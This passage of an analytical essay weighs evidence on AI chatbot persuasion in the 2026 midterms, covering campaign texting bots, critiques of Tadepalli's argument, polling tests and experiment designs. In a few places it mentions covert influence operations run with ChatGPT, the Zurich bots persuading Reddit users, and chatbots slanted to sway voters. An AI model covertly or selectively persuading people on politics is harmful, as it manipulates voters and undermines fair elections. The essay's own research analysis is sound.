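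The best-documented case is the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia. It told CBS News that it had sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a back-and-forth conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, reported more than 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts, or about 1.2%. Together with the 0.9% from the Meta ads, these figures suggest that one or two people in a hundred will talk to a political chatbot when a text or ad invites them to.

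Vector has also given a much higher figure. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, told KERA News that 5–10% of people respond. At that rate, the 2.5 million texts he cited would have drawn responses from at least 125,000 people, but he counted only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Requests to stop texting and multiple texts to the same person may account for some of the difference.

None of these figures shows whether anyone changed their vote. The texting bots also did not use the methods that worked best in trials. Vector trained its bots in deep canvassing, which did poorly in the *Science* study. Convos advises campaigns to have their bots write a sentence and ask a question, but the AI that beat the debaters wrote far longer messages. Long messages might discourage the few voters who reply, so a campaign may have to choose between keeping people in the conversation and persuading them.

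Campaigns also wanted the conversations to help them decide whom to contact again. Convos scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate, and Parsi used the scores to find and phone people who disagreed with him.

### Tadepalli's case against the studies

In his November 2026 essay, Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, but they aren't. His evidence comes from the midterms and social media.

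He writes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, that Republicans were responsible for about 90% of that spending, and that Republicans lost badly. This is weak evidence about the trials, because the studies he wants to test measured conversations rather than ads.

His figures on text messages are more relevant, but they combine two sources. He writes that in one campaign only 1.7% of voters responded, and that 10–20% of those stayed for an hour or more. Both numbers are in the CBS News report, but the first comes from Parsi's campaign and the second from Santalucia, who was speaking about people who reply in general. Multiplying them would give 40 to 80 hour-long conversations for Parsi, which nobody reported. The 1.7% also counts conversations, so some people may have sent a reply that led nowhere. The hour may mean less than it seems to, because KERA News attributes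 the same 10–20% to people who exchange ten or more texts, which can easily take an hour if there are gaps between them.

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else replied. These failures fit his explanation well, but the report dates from 2024, before the models that beat expert persuaders existed. It also covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and successful ones are less likely to be among them. The Zurich bots on Reddit are a partial counterexample. They earned deltas from unpaid strangers, but on a forum where people ask for counterarguments.

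His explanation is that trials are "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) share much of this view. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, they expect most people to keep consuming little political news and lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to produce at scale.

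Tadepalli is right that nobody should read a 12.9-point effect as a forecast of election results. But the lack of visible influence in 2026 doesn't contradict the trials. If each of Vector's 35,000 conversations had the 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, the conversations would have changed about 1,750 votes spread over many races, too few to notice.

### Whether polling errors can settle it

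Tadepalli considers polling his most compelling evidence. He argues that if AI messages had changed minds, voters should have swung late toward the side that used them most, and polls would have partly missed that swing. Republicans spent more on AI ads, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This test has several problems. Polls already include people who changed their minds before they were surveyed, so persuasion would cause a polling error only if it came very late or changed turnout. Polls also miss by several points for ordinary reasons, such as who agrees to answer. The same error would also fit the opposite explanation, because Vector and Parsi were both on the Democratic side. That explanation is implausible too, since a few tens of thousands of conversations can't move the country by four points. At most, the polls make a huge, late and one-sided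 effect unlikely.

An experiment could settle the question, but the obvious design would fail. To compare voters who get AI texts with voters who don't, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 3.92 / *d*²

where *d* is the difference to detect, written as a fraction. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect on an outcome that about half of people choose.) If 1.7% of those texted have a conversation and it changes 5% of their votes, *d* is 0.00085, and each group needs about 5.4 million people.

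A better design would wait until voters reply, then randomly give them either a persuasive conversation or a neutral one. With this design, *d* is 0.05, and about 1,600 people per group are enough if they answer a survey after the election. A firm with 35,000 conversations could have done this in 2026, even if only a tenth of its voters had answered the survey.

### Chatbots that people already use

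The strongest reason for concern is that some chatbots already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Chen and colleagues warn in their 2026 benchmark that malicious actors who gained control of such systems could use people's reliance on them for mass persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them. Two rival campaigns with equally good chatbots would largely cancel each other out, but that would not offset a slant in a chatbot that voters on both sides use.

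The 0.2 points in the opening example is probably too high for a slant of this kind. It assumes that a fifth of voters discuss the election with the same chatbot and that the chatbot argues as openly as those in the trials. An obvious slant might also make the chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. A slant subtle enough to go unnoticed would probably persuade less, and outsiders could look for it by asking the chatbot the same questions about both candidates.

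Attitude change may also be the wrong measure of AI's political influence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition on subjects such as nuclear disarmament by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers suggest that studies of attitudes overlook people who already agree but haven't acted. A chatbot that got more of one side's supporters to vote could affect a close election without changing anyone's opinion. However, the participants in this study, too, were paid to talk to the AI.

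The effect of repeated conversations is the largest unknown. If each one has the same effect as the first, the total shift settles at

shift per conversation / (1 − share that lasts until the next one)

If each conversation produced a 3-point shift and a third of it remained after a month, monthly conversations would level off at a total shift of 4.5 points, not much more than the effect of one conversation. Daily conversations fading at the same monthly rate would level off at more than 80 points, which is absurd. Later conversations must add less than the first, since people will have heard the arguments before, but no trial has measured how much less. Researchers could measure this with volunteers who agree in advance to use a chatbot for several months without knowing which side it favors.
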